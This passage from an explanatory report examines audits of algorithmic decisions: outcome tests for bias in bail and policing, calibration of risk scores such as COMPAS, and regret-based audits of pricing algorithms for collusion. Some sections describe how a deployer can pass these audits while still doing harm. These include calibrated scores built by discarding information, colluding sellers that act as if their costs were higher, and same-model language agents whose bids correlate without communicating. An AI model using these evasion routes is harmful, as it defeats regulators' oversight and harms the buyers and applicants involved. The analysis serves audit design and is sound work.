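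Hull acknowledges that accurate statistical discrimination may be undesirable or even illegal. An auditor might instead ask whether Black and white defendants who would behave equally well if released have the same chance of release. Judges with equal marginal rates can fail this test. Hull adds that treating equally qualified people equally on average generally requires unequal marginal rates. A judge who sought that kind of equality would therefore usually fail the marginal test.

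### When judges care about more than misconduct

In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argue that even perfect knowledge of marginal outcomes may provide no evidence about bias when judges weigh other considerations that vary from one defendant to another.

Suppose a judge accepts a misconduct risk of up to 30% from parents of young children, because detention would harm the children, and up to 20% from everyone else. The judge applies these limits to Black and white defendants alike. If parents make up 80% of marginal white defendants but only 20% of marginal Black defendants, the marginal misconduct rates are 28% and 22%. An auditor would conclude that the judge holds Black defendants to a stricter standard. This can happen even if parents are equally common in both groups overall, because the marginal rates depend on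 which defendants are close to the limits.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the judge lowers both limits by 3 percentage points for Black defendants, to 27% and 17%. If parents make up half of marginal Black defendants and 20% of marginal white ones, both marginal rates are 22%, so the judge passes despite being stricter with every Black defendant.

Canay and colleagues prove that the marginal test works if the judge's cut-off can depend on the defendant's race but not on anything the researcher does not observe. Economists call a model with this restriction the *extended Roy model*. In the bail example, the condition fails if judges worry about a particular defendant's job or family, are prejudiced against a defendant's way of speaking, or make prediction errors that vary with the type of case. The condition is more plausible for loan officers, who have a well-measured objective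 and strong incentives to pursue it.

Hull's reply is largely about how to define bias. Canay and colleagues ask whether a judge's cut-off would differ between two defendants who differed only in race. Hull asks whether the judge's decisions could be explained by a single cut-off applied to some accurate prediction that takes race into account. By Hull's standard, the judge who worries about defendants' children is biased, because the decisions depart from the mandate to control misconduct. Hull argues that Canay and colleagues' definition requires researchers to specify what information a judge had, which is often hard even in principle.

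Whichever definition is better, an auditor can learn little from a pass about whether a decision-maker gives weight to others. Judges who care only about misconduct and predict it accurately have equal marginal rates across races. Judges who also care about the harm that detention does to particular people may have unequal marginal rates, even if they apply the same rules to every race.

### Why better tests are easier for the optimizer

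Inframarginality can make an optimizer fail an outcome test for reasons unrelated to its objective. Each of the new methods tries to remove this problem, which makes the test better at detecting departures from the deployer's optimum. Suppose that 30% of banks at the optimum fail an ordinary outcome test only because their groups of applicants have different spreads of risk. If a better test reduces that share to 1%, an auditor looking for prejudice will get far fewer false alarms.

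The better test lowers the maximum value of a pass to an auditor who wants to know whether a bank gives any weight to its borrowers. Under Bayes' rule, a pass on the ordinary test can multiply the odds that the bank does by at most 1/0.70, or about 1.43, and a pass on the better test by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

The officers who required a 40% chance of guilt before searching a heavily searched group and 30% elsewhere would fail a threshold test that worked perfectly. The test would recover those two numbers, and an auditor would report discrimination against everyone outside the protected group. Measuring marginal cases directly would lead to the same verdict. The robust outcome test is more lenient, because it is inconclusive if the protected group is higher risk and officers still search it more often. The officers fail it only if they hold back so much that they search the protected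 group less often than everyone else. This leniency can also benefit moderately prejudiced officers.

### State troopers in Texas

Real police can be far enough from the optimum for these tests to be useful. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied about 5 million speeding stops by the Texas Highway Patrol between 2009 and 2015. Troopers searched 2.2% of the Black motorists they stopped, 1.2% of the Hispanic motorists and 0.8% of the white motorists. They found contraband in 33% of the searches of Black motorists, 25% of those of Hispanic motorists and 37% of those of white motorists.

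Feigenberg and Miller compared troopers who made stops in the same areas at similar times. If troopers search the most suspicious motorists first, those who search more often should have a lower success rate, because they also search people who look less suspicious. The researchers found no such decline. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband twice as often. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared stops of the same motorist by different troopers, and stops on either side of the borders between patrol areas. Troopers apparently could not tell which of the motorists they might search were more likely to be carrying contraband.

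Average and marginal success rates were therefore about the same, so inframarginality was not a problem. Marginal success rates were similar for Black and white motorists but lower for Hispanic motorists. By the marginal test, the troopers were biased against Hispanic motorists but not against Black motorists, although they searched Black motorists almost three times as often as white motorists. Feigenberg and Miller call this a limitation of Becker's test. This resembles Chakravarty's invented example, in which police could shift searches from one group to another without losing any finds.

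They estimate that troopers could search all three groups at the same rate, carry out the same number of searches overall and find more contraband. The marginal test detected the excess searches of Hispanic motorists, which reduced the amount of contraband police found. It missed the gap between Black and white motorists because that gap barely reduced the amount found.

These estimates would be too optimistic if motorists carried more contraband once troopers searched their group less, as in the model of Knowles and colleagues. Feigenberg and Miller found little sign of this. When Texas sent many more troopers to the Mexican border region in 2014, searches rose sharply but the hit rate barely changed. Feigenberg and Miller caution that troopers might also respond to new rules in unexpected ways, such as resisting them.

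*Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2024) found a similar pattern for income. Police were more likely to search low-income motorists, but those searches were less likely to uncover contraband. Motorists stopped in more than one vehicle were more likely to be searched when the vehicle suggested that they were poor. The researchers estimate that police would find more contraband if they did not profile motorists by vehicle. They offer suggestive evidence that police do so partly because arresting poorer people causes officers less hassle. A system that maximized the amount of contraband found would have no reason to save officers that hassle.

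## Why accurate prediction produces calibration

Outcome tests evaluate decisions, but auditors can also examine the scores that software produces for many lenders and courts, such as an applicant's estimated chance of repaying a loan. They usually check whether these scores are calibrated. As the lending example showed, a bank interested only in profit also wants calibrated forecasts, and there is a mathematical limit on how badly calibrated an accurate score can be.

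### Four properties of a score

Suppose a bank scores 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. Its information lets it distinguish only two types of applicant, those with a 90% chance of repaying and those with a 40% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 90% (of whom would repay) | 80 (72) | 40 (36) |
| Applicants with a score of 40% (of whom would repay) | 20 (8) | 60 (24) |
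| Share of the group who would repay | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of the whole group | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of those who would repay | 85% | 70% |
| Average score of those who would default | 60% | 45% |

Let f be the score, A the group, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. E[Y | f, A], the average of Y among applicants with a given score in a given group, is the share of them who would repay.

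- *Group calibration* requires E[Y | f, A] = f. Among people with a score of 90%, 90% repay, whichever group they belong to.
- *Sufficiency* requires E[Y | f, A] = E[Y | f]. The same score goes with the same repayment rate in both groups, but the rate need not match the score.
- *Separation* requires scores to be distributed alike across groups among people with the same true outcome. For averages, this means E[f | Y, A] = E[f | Y].
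- *Independence* requires scores to be distributed alike across groups, whatever the outcomes. For averages, E[f | A] = E[f].

Calibration implies sufficiency, but the reverse is not true. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the extreme example of an inverted score, which reports a 90% risk as 10%. The score is miscalibrated, but it satisfies sufficiency because each reported value corresponds to the same actual risk in both groups.

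The bank's scores have only the first two of the four properties. If the bank lends only to applicants with a score of 90%, it turns away 10% of the people in group A who would have repaid (8 of 80) and 40% of those in group B (24 of 60).

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these properties concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the ratings of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The journalists counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk rating. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk rating.

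Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant the same thing for both races. In the journalists' own figures, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in individual scores. Among defendants with a score of 7, for instance, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

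So the journalists objected that the tool lacked separation, and the company defended it on grounds of sufficiency. ProPublica replied that the tool might serve its customers, mainly judges, but that it looks very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly classifies as future criminals. In this report's terms, the courts are the deployer and the defendants are the affected parties.

Some of these figures are too high because of a data-processing error. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall two-year reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, but it hardly affects the error rates that started the dispute.

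### Why a score cannot have every property

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for incompatible things. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk rating, and FNR the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating. Then

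FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the higher-risk rating were correct 60% of the time for both races and missed 35% of reoffenders of both races, the formula would give false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Some critics had objected that the journalists set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at higher cut-offs too.

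Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can be calibrated within each group and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in every group only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate.

A little algebra shows why. Let p now be the share of a group who would repay, x the average score of those people, and y the average score of those who would default. In a calibrated score, the group's average score equals its repayment rate, so

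px + (1 − p)y = p, or equivalently y = p(1 − x + y)

Separation requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if y = 0 and 1 − x + y = 0, so x = 1. Everyone who would repay then has a score of 100% and everyone who would default has a score of 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

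This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a bank cares about its applicants. Suppose the bank in the example worries about the creditworthy people it turns away in group B, and raises that group's scores until those who would repay have an average score of 85%, as in group A. It will then fail a calibration audit, which a bank that never thought about these people would pass.

Calibration and equal error rates can be partly reconciled. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibration of the score but equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decision based on it. They show that both can hold at a single cut-off if the data are informative enough, and they construct such scores for COMPAS. The resulting decisions will generally differ from those based on the most accurate predictions, so a deployer interested only in accuracy has no reason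 to adopt them.

### From small errors to calibration

Liu and colleagues show in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* which property a system will end up with if its developers train it only to predict well. The impossibility results leave this open.

The theorem uses *excess risk*, the amount by which a predictor's average loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With squared loss, a score of 90% has a loss of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the applicant repays and 0.81 if the applicant defaults. The best possible predictor gives each person the score q = E[Y | X, A], the repayment rate among people with the same recorded features X and group A.

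The *calibration gap* is the average distance between f and E[Y | f, A], and the *sufficiency gap* is the average distance between E[Y | f] and E[Y | f, A]. The theorem is that both gaps are at most

4 × √(excess risk/κ)

where κ depends on how sharply the loss function penalizes errors and equals 1 for squared loss. The calibration half of the proof is short for squared loss, and it gives a tighter limit.

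1. If a person's true chance of repaying is q, the expected loss from a score f is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). No predictor can avoid the second term, so the excess risk is the average of (f − q)².
2. By the tower property, which lets one average in stages, the share who repay among people in one group with one score equals the average of their individual chances q. So the calibration error at that score, f − E[Y | f, A], is the average of f − q among those people.
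3. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The squared calibration error at each score is therefore at most the average of (f − q)² there. Averaged over everyone, it is at most the excess risk.
4. By the same inequality, the average size of an error is at most the square root of the average squared error. So the calibration gap is at most √(excess risk).

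Forecasting errors among people with the same score partly cancel out, so their average error cannot exceed the typical individual error. With an excess risk of 0.0001, scores are typically about 0.01 (1 percentage point) away from the best possible ones, so the calibration gap is at most 0.01. The general theorem limits both the calibration and sufficiency gaps to 0.04, with the factor of 4 coming from the harder bound on sufficiency.

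Fairness does not appear in the proof, and the developer need not know which groups an auditor will choose. Liu and colleagues also construct a worst-case example in which no method of learning a linear score from the same data does substantially better. A developer who cares about calibration for its own sake may therefore have nothing extra to show an auditor.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because large errors there barely affect the overall average. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, an overall excess risk of 0.0001 still allows an average calibration error of 10 percentage points in that group.

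Calibration can also fail when the score ignores group membership. The best possible predictor in the theorem knows each person's group, so a model without that information can have a high excess risk however much data it learns from. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, and the version of COMPAS used there did not account for this. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied had the same problem, because the law forbade it to use race and gender. In such cases, a deployer that does as well as its data and the law permit can still fail a calibration audit.

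### Better forecasts and unequal scores

Liu and colleagues prove a second result about separation. Define the *separation gap* as the average distance between E[f | Y, A] and E[f | Y]. It is at least

C × Q − 2 × √(excess risk/κ)

Q is the average distance between each group's base rate and the overall rate. C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the best possible predictor cannot explain. In the loan example, the base rates are 80% and 60% and the overall rate is 70%, so Q is 0.1. C is about 0.71 because the bank can tell only two types apart, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The separation gap of the best possible score is therefore at least Q times C, or 0.071, and calculating the gap directly from the table gives exactly that value.

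For a bad forecaster with an excess risk of 0.01, the bound is negative, so the scores might satisfy separation. At an excess risk of 0.001 the gap must be at least 0.008, and at 0.0001 at least 0.051. As the bank's forecasts improve, they are guaranteed to become calibrated but can no longer satisfy separation. A similar bound applies to independence. C, and with it the bound on separation, approaches zero only where the data allow nearly perfect prediction.

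Liu and colleagues tested this in practice by training logistic regression models, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, without any fairness constraint. In one dataset, UCI Adult, the task was to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender. When they withheld the group attribute from the model, calibration worsened only slightly. Calibration also held approximately for groups that played no special part in training, such as combinations of race and gender.

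The researchers could not measure excess risk directly, because nobody knows the best possible predictor for real data, so they varied the amount of training data and the number of features. With more data, the loss and the sufficiency gap fell together, and for race the sufficiency gap approached zero, but the separation gap did not shrink. With fewer features, the loss and the sufficiency gap rose.

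They repeated the exercise on the Broward County defendants with their own seven-feature model. The estimates were noisier because the dataset is much smaller, but for race the sufficiency gap again fell with more data, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03.

Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where we would expect unconstrained learning, given enough data, to be fair anyway. I think this is right, so passing the audit should not reassure anyone who doubts that maximizing accuracy is enough to make a developer fair, and anyone who already trusts that it is enough learns little about fairness from a pass.

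### Calibrated scores from bad forecasters

Accuracy leads to calibration, but a predictor can be calibrated without being accurate. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor that gives everyone their group's average is perfectly calibrated. In the example, the bank would score everyone in group A at 80% and everyone in group B at 60%. The calibration gap would be zero, but the excess risk would be 0.05, 500 times the 0.0001 considered above.

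The bank would also lose its profit. As before, it gains £100 when a loan is repaid and loses £400 on a default. With the original scores, it lends to the 120 applicants who have a 90% chance of repaying and expects to make £50 on each, or £6,000 in all. With the group averages, it refuses everyone in group B and can only break even on group A.

A prejudiced bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by deliberately ignoring information. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who mostly live in postal districts with high default rates. Within each district, Black and white applicants default about equally often. The bank scores people only by their district and ignores their incomes and credit histories. Its scores are calibrated by race, because Black and white applicants with the same score default about equally often, and the bank can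 use them to justify refusing nearly every Black applicant. Corbett-Davies and Goel note the resemblance to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

This bank is not at the deployer optimum, because it gives up profitable loans to creditworthy Black applicants. The calibration audit still does not detect this behavior, which Becker would have called a taste for discrimination.

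Discarding information can also protect a favoured group. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a malicious official detains every defendant whose risk score is above 30%. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% would reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black defendants.

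A pass therefore shows neither skill nor good intent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that an auditor cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether the scores are honest estimates or were deliberately designed. The auditor would also need the information that the bank or official left out. With the applicants' files, for example, an auditor could build a competing model and discover that many of the people the bank refused were good risks.

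### The case for requiring calibration anyway

There is still good reason to require calibration, because it removes an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that anyone using a score has this incentive when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups.

Miscalibration can also do harm. COMPAS overstates women's risk of reoffending in Broward County, so a court that detained everyone above a certain score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a court that took gender into account could detain fewer people, especially women, with no loss of public safety. Some judges apparently adjust for gender in their heads already, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. An audit for calibration by gender detects this fault,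 and fixing it helps both the court and the women affected.

Loi and Heitz (2022) use a film recommender to make a moral argument in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* The recommender predicts how likely Ann and Bob are to enjoy each film, and they watch those above 50%. Its scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Ann makes the best choices her information allows, while Bob watches films he dislikes and misses others he would have enjoyed. Loi and Heitz argue that if this happens to men in general, the recommender discriminates against them.

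Equal error rates would not necessarily fix this. Suppose an enjoyable film is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and the recommender wrongly suggests films to men and women equally often. If a wrong suggestion has a 10% chance of pleasing a man and a 40% chance of pleasing a woman, its average value is −0.8 for men and −0.2 for women.

Loi and Heitz do not think calibration is always necessary, however. In their second example, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The label comes from a calibrated score, but the cut-offs differ for men and women to make the error rates equal, so the label itself is not calibrated. If the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, then men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm, and Loi and Heitz see no discrimination. They acknowledge that a different account of the harms could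 change the answer.

The requirement is most convincing in cases like Bob's, where people rely on the score to make decisions about their own lives. Prisoners seeking parole don't use the label to make decisions, and what matters to them is whether the judge releases them.

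## Auditing pricing algorithms by how well they optimize

An accurate forecaster automatically passes a calibration audit. Researchers have also proposed auditing pricing software with a test that good optimizers are meant to pass. The deployer is the seller, and the affected parties are its buyers.

The audit is a response to simulations in which competing algorithms settled on high prices without being told to collude. American courts generally look for an express agreement between sellers, and algorithms that never communicate leave no evidence of one. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose looking for collusion in the sales records instead. A colluding seller keeps its price above the one that would earn it the most given its rivals' prices, so a seller that charges the most profitable price is not colluding. The paper includes this principle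 among its design goals as "optimizing is not collusion".

### Calibrated regret

Suppose a shop buys an item for £2 and sells it for £6 on 50 quiet days and £10 on 50 busy days. The table gives the daily profit at three prices, with the number of items sold in brackets.

| | At £6 | At £8 | At £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet days, when the shop charged £6 | £40 (10) | £24 (4) | £16 (2) |
| Busy days, when the shop charged £10 | £64 (16) | £90 (15) | £80 (10) |

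The shop earned an average of £60 a day. The best single price, £8, would have earned £57 a day. But if the shop had charged £8 whenever it charged £10, it would have earned £10 more on every busy day, or £5 more a day on average. On quiet days, £6 was already the best price.

The shop's *calibrated regret* is therefore £5 a day. This is what a seller could have gained in hindsight by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price. Economists also call it swap regret. In symbols, it is

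max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(p)) − u(p)], where u(p) = (p − c) × x(p)

The sum runs over T rounds of selling, and c is the cost of a unit. In each round, p is the price and x(p) is the quantity that would have sold at price p. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, while rivals' prices stay as they were.

A weaker measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. The shop has no regret by that measure. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could exploit this. The seller can recognize buyers who would pay little for anything, and it charges them a low price. It charges everyone else the same high price as its rival. No single price would earn more, but the seller would gain by slightly undercutting its rival whenever it charges the high price, so its calibrated regret is positive.

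### How the audit works

The seller's algorithm chooses each price at random, using probabilities that it updates as it learns. In every round, the seller logs those probabilities, the price it charged and the quantity it sold.

The auditor then has to estimate what would have sold at other prices. Suppose the algorithm had a 10% chance of charging £8, did so, and sold 15 items. The auditor divides 15 by 10% and records 150 sales at £8 for that round, and zero at every other price. If the algorithm had charged something else, the auditor would have recorded zero at £8. These estimates are far off in any one round but correct on average, since a tenth of 150 is 15.

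The auditor also needs the seller's costs but usually knows only a range, so it calculates the regret for each cost in the range and uses the lowest figure. The seller passes if this figure, plus a margin for statistical error, is at most twice the regulator's target. Hartline and colleagues call such a seller *plausibly* non-collusive, because some believable cost would make its prices sensible.

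The margin is large when the algorithm rarely tries some prices, so an innocent seller that experiments too little will fail the audit. The seller can fix this by occasionally setting a random price, which loses little profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. Its auditor assumes that sales at an untried price equal sales at the next lower price the seller did try, which is the highest figure the data allow.

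The audit needs a lot of data. With ten possible prices up to 1, a regret target of 0.01, 95% confidence and each price tried at least 1% of the time, the formula in both papers guarantees a reliable verdict only after about 170 billion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, but according to the 2025 paper, the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

### Two competing sellers

In the main example of Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither value exceeds its price. If each seller chooses its best price given the other's, they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If they collude, they charge about 0.60 and 0.66 and earn more in total.

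At the collusive prices, the first seller earns 0.171 per buyer. If the second seller kept charging 0.66, the first could earn 0.177 by cutting its price to 0.52, so its calibrated regret is about 0.006. The second seller's regret is about 0.009. At the competitive prices, neither seller has any regret.

Buyers benefit if the audit deters this collusion. Their surplus, which is the value they place on what they buy minus what they pay, averages 0.12 per buyer at the collusive prices and 0.19 at the competitive ones. It would be 0.52 if both products sold at cost. The sellers in this example care only about profit, so the increase from 0.12 to 0.19 comes entirely from competition between them.

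### A monopolist with no regret

Now suppose there is only one seller, with a unit cost of 0.1, and that a share 1 − p of buyers will buy at price p. The seller's profit per potential buyer is

(p − 0.1)(1 − p)

This is highest at a price of 0.55, where it equals 0.2025. A monopolist that charges 0.55 in every round passes the audit, because no other price would have earned more and its calibrated regret is therefore zero.

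Buyers' surplus is (1 − p)²/2, which is 0.101 at this price and would be 0.405 if the price equaled cost. The monopolist passes the audit while leaving buyers a quarter of the surplus they would have if it priced at cost.

The pass is correct as a verdict on collusion, since a monopolist has nobody to collude with. Hartline and colleagues do not present the audit as a test of concern for buyers. But in this case, a regulator who took a pass to mean that buyers were getting a good deal would be badly mistaken.

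A seller that cares about buyers may fail the audit. If the monopolist sold at cost, its regret would be 0.2025, all the profit it gave up. Even a small price cut would add slightly to its regret.

The same happens in the market with two sellers. Suppose the second charges the competitive price of 0.55 and the first, to benefit buyers, charges 0.40 instead of 0.50. The first seller's regret is then about 0.010 per buyer, compared with 0.006 if it had colluded. Regret measures how much profit a seller forgoes, whether its price is too high or too low. An auditor who knew the seller's costs could therefore pass the colluder and fail the generous seller.

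The 2025 paper accepts that sellers who do not optimize will fail the audit, and argues that using a non-optimizing algorithm "is unlikely to serve any reasonable business purpose" for a seller seeking profit. That is fair for most companies, but a consumer co-operative or a public utility might have a good reason to charge less than the most profitable price. An auditor would have to exempt such a seller or check whether its prices are too high or too low.

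### High prices without threats

Economists usually explain high prices among competing sellers by saying that either each seller threatens to punish any rival that cuts its price, or some seller is failing to maximize profit. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe a third possibility in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024).

In their simplest model, two sellers have no costs, buyers will pay up to 1, and whoever charges less gets all the sales. Competition normally drives the price almost to zero. The first seller, the learner, uses a *no-regret algorithm*, whose average regret shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does. The second seller ignores the learner and draws a random price between 0 and 1 in each round.

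If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, which the algorithm will gradually find. The rival then undercuts the learner half the time, at an average price of 0.25. The learner earns 0.25 per round, the rival earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375 on average. Both sellers do far better than they would by competing, even though the rival never reacts to anything and so cannot threaten the learner.

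Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. If the learner uses any no-regret algorithm and the rival earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, the average price stays at or above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers share in the gains. The proven fractions are small, but the rival can do much better than random pricing. In numerical calculations, its best fixed mix of prices raised the average price to about 2/e, or 74%, of the monopoly price. This mix makes the learner almost indifferent between a wide range of prices, with a slight incentive to choose those near the top.

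The learner can even be an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, which the audit is designed to pass. If the rival then plays its best fixed mix, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Both sellers are therefore optimizing without making threats, yet prices are still close to the monopoly level.

In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would fail the audit. In the example with random prices, the learner always charges about 0.5, so the rival could have earned almost 0.5 per round by always charging slightly less. It earned 0.125, so its regret was about 0.375. If both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, they cannot keep their prices above the competitive level, so the audit works if the regulator applies it to both. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also stress that both sellers need to meet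 the standard.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but draw different conclusions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of collusion may need to cover strategies without threats. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, leaves open whether a seller that leads prices upwards is colluding. Such a seller looks the same as one that charges too much out of ignorance, and neither is behaving competitively. A follower that maximizes its profit given the leader's high price is behaving competitively and passes the audit, even though it profits from the arrangement.

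The rival's failure is also an exception to the rule that a perfect optimizer passes. If the rival undercut the learner in every round, the learner would cut its own price in response, and the profits would disappear. A seller that looks far enough ahead will therefore keep its prices high and accept the regret. Calibrated regret leaves out the learner's response because it holds other sellers' prices fixed. The 2024 paper makes this choice deliberately, and treats algorithms that account for rivals' reactions as a problem for competition.

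A perfect optimizer therefore passes an audit for low calibrated regret automatically if it is a monopolist or is too small to influence its rivals. The audit does constrain a seller that maximizes long-run profit and can influence its rivals, and that constraint protects buyers.

### Acting as if costs were higher

A colluding seller can still pass if the auditor does not know its costs. Sellers could charge too much by acting as though their costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led them to lower prices, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper. They accept this because courts face the same difficulty with human sellers.

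The 2025 paper shows that it can happen without anybody lying. In its simulation of the two-seller market, the sellers set prices using Q-learning, a common method by which software learns from rewards. The algorithms received their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and competed for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. In most runs, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The algorithms had no memory of past rounds, so they could not punish a rival for its earlier prices. The high prices came from errors in their estimates of what each price would earn.

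The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows that its cost is close to 0.1, and passes if the regulator thinks 0.3 is possible. A price of 0.60 would be about right for a seller with a cost of 0.26 facing a rival that charged 0.65.

Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in a given market. They add that companies selling pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

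Uncertainty about costs can also help a generous seller pass the audit. A monopolist with a cost of 0.1 that charges 0.50 gives up some profit for its buyers' benefit. But 0.50 would be the optimal price for a monopolist with no costs, so an auditor who can't rule out zero costs will pass it. Inferring from a seller's price how much weight it gives to buyers would require much better information about costs than this audit does.

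### Coordination that is invisible in one seller's records

Hartline and colleagues designed the audit so that a seller could pass or fail on its own records. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a kind of coordination that does not show up in any one party's prices. It studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so the coordinating companies are the buyers and the victim is the seller.

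Each company's bids vary in ways that an outsider cannot explain. Suppose two companies' bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bids vary independently, the higher bid is 2/3 on average. If they are always equal, it is only 1/2 on average, so the seller receives less. But each company's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, with no pattern over time. A test that uses only one company's bids and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will therefore flag exactly 5% of coordinating ones, however much data it has.

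This proof does not cover the regret audit, which also considers what other bids would have earned. Perfectly coordinated bidders have some regret, because each could gain by deviating. But honest bidders whose bids contain random noise also have regret, and in simulations coordination did not increase regret. An auditor lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore pass the coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues leave the general claim as a conjecture, and it depends on the unexplained variation being noise. If honest bidders optimized almost perfectly, the auditor could set a stricter standard and catch the coordinated ones.

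Companies might end up coordinating in this way by using the same language model. Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in a simulated auction, each under three different prompts. After controlling for everything the bidders could see about each order, the correlation was 0.053 between bids from two copies of the same model and 0.0001 between bids from different models. The same-model correlation is weak and disappeared when the researchers made the models' outputs more random, but it arose without any communication or instruction to coordinate.

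Comparing bidders can reveal coordination, but innocent explanations are common. In 24 days of data from an auction on the Ethereum blockchain, many pairs of bidders were closely correlated, often because one operator lawfully ran several identities. Xu and colleagues estimate that a regulator willing to flag 5% of innocent pairs would have to ignore any correlation below a cut-off somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. Collecting more data would not lower the cut-off.

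### A stricter standard that algorithms cannot learn

Some lawmakers want to go further and stop pricing algorithms from exchanging any information, even implicitly through the prices they set. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that this would rule out competent learning. Algorithms that achieve vanishing calibrated regret already exist, but the paper considers a stricter standard, which also requires that a seller earn no more than the best single price would have earned. A seller that earns more must have benefited from information about when to charge which price.

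A simplified version of their proof has three actions. The first earns 0.5 per round in the first half of the game and loses 1 per round in the second half. The second loses 1 per round in the first half and earns 1 per round in the second. The third always earns nothing. No single action makes a profit over the whole game. But a player with no calibrated regret must choose the first action throughout the first half, because it cannot know that conditions are about to change, and then the second action for at least half of the remaining rounds. Its average profit is at least 0.25 per round, so it has benefited from information merely by learning well.

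The full result covers a broad class of algorithms that adjust gradually. It relies on games constructed to be difficult, so it does not show that every real market would have this problem. It is still an argument against a blanket ban. Hartline and colleagues instead recommend statistical tests on sales data, with legal protection for algorithms that pass. A regulator who followed this advice would choose a standard partly because profit-seeking algorithms can meet it.

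### Language models that set prices

Companies can now ask a language model to set prices. The model works only from instructions and a record of past sales, with no built-in formula for regret or profit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested such models in simulated markets, including one where the cheaper of two identical products takes all the sales.

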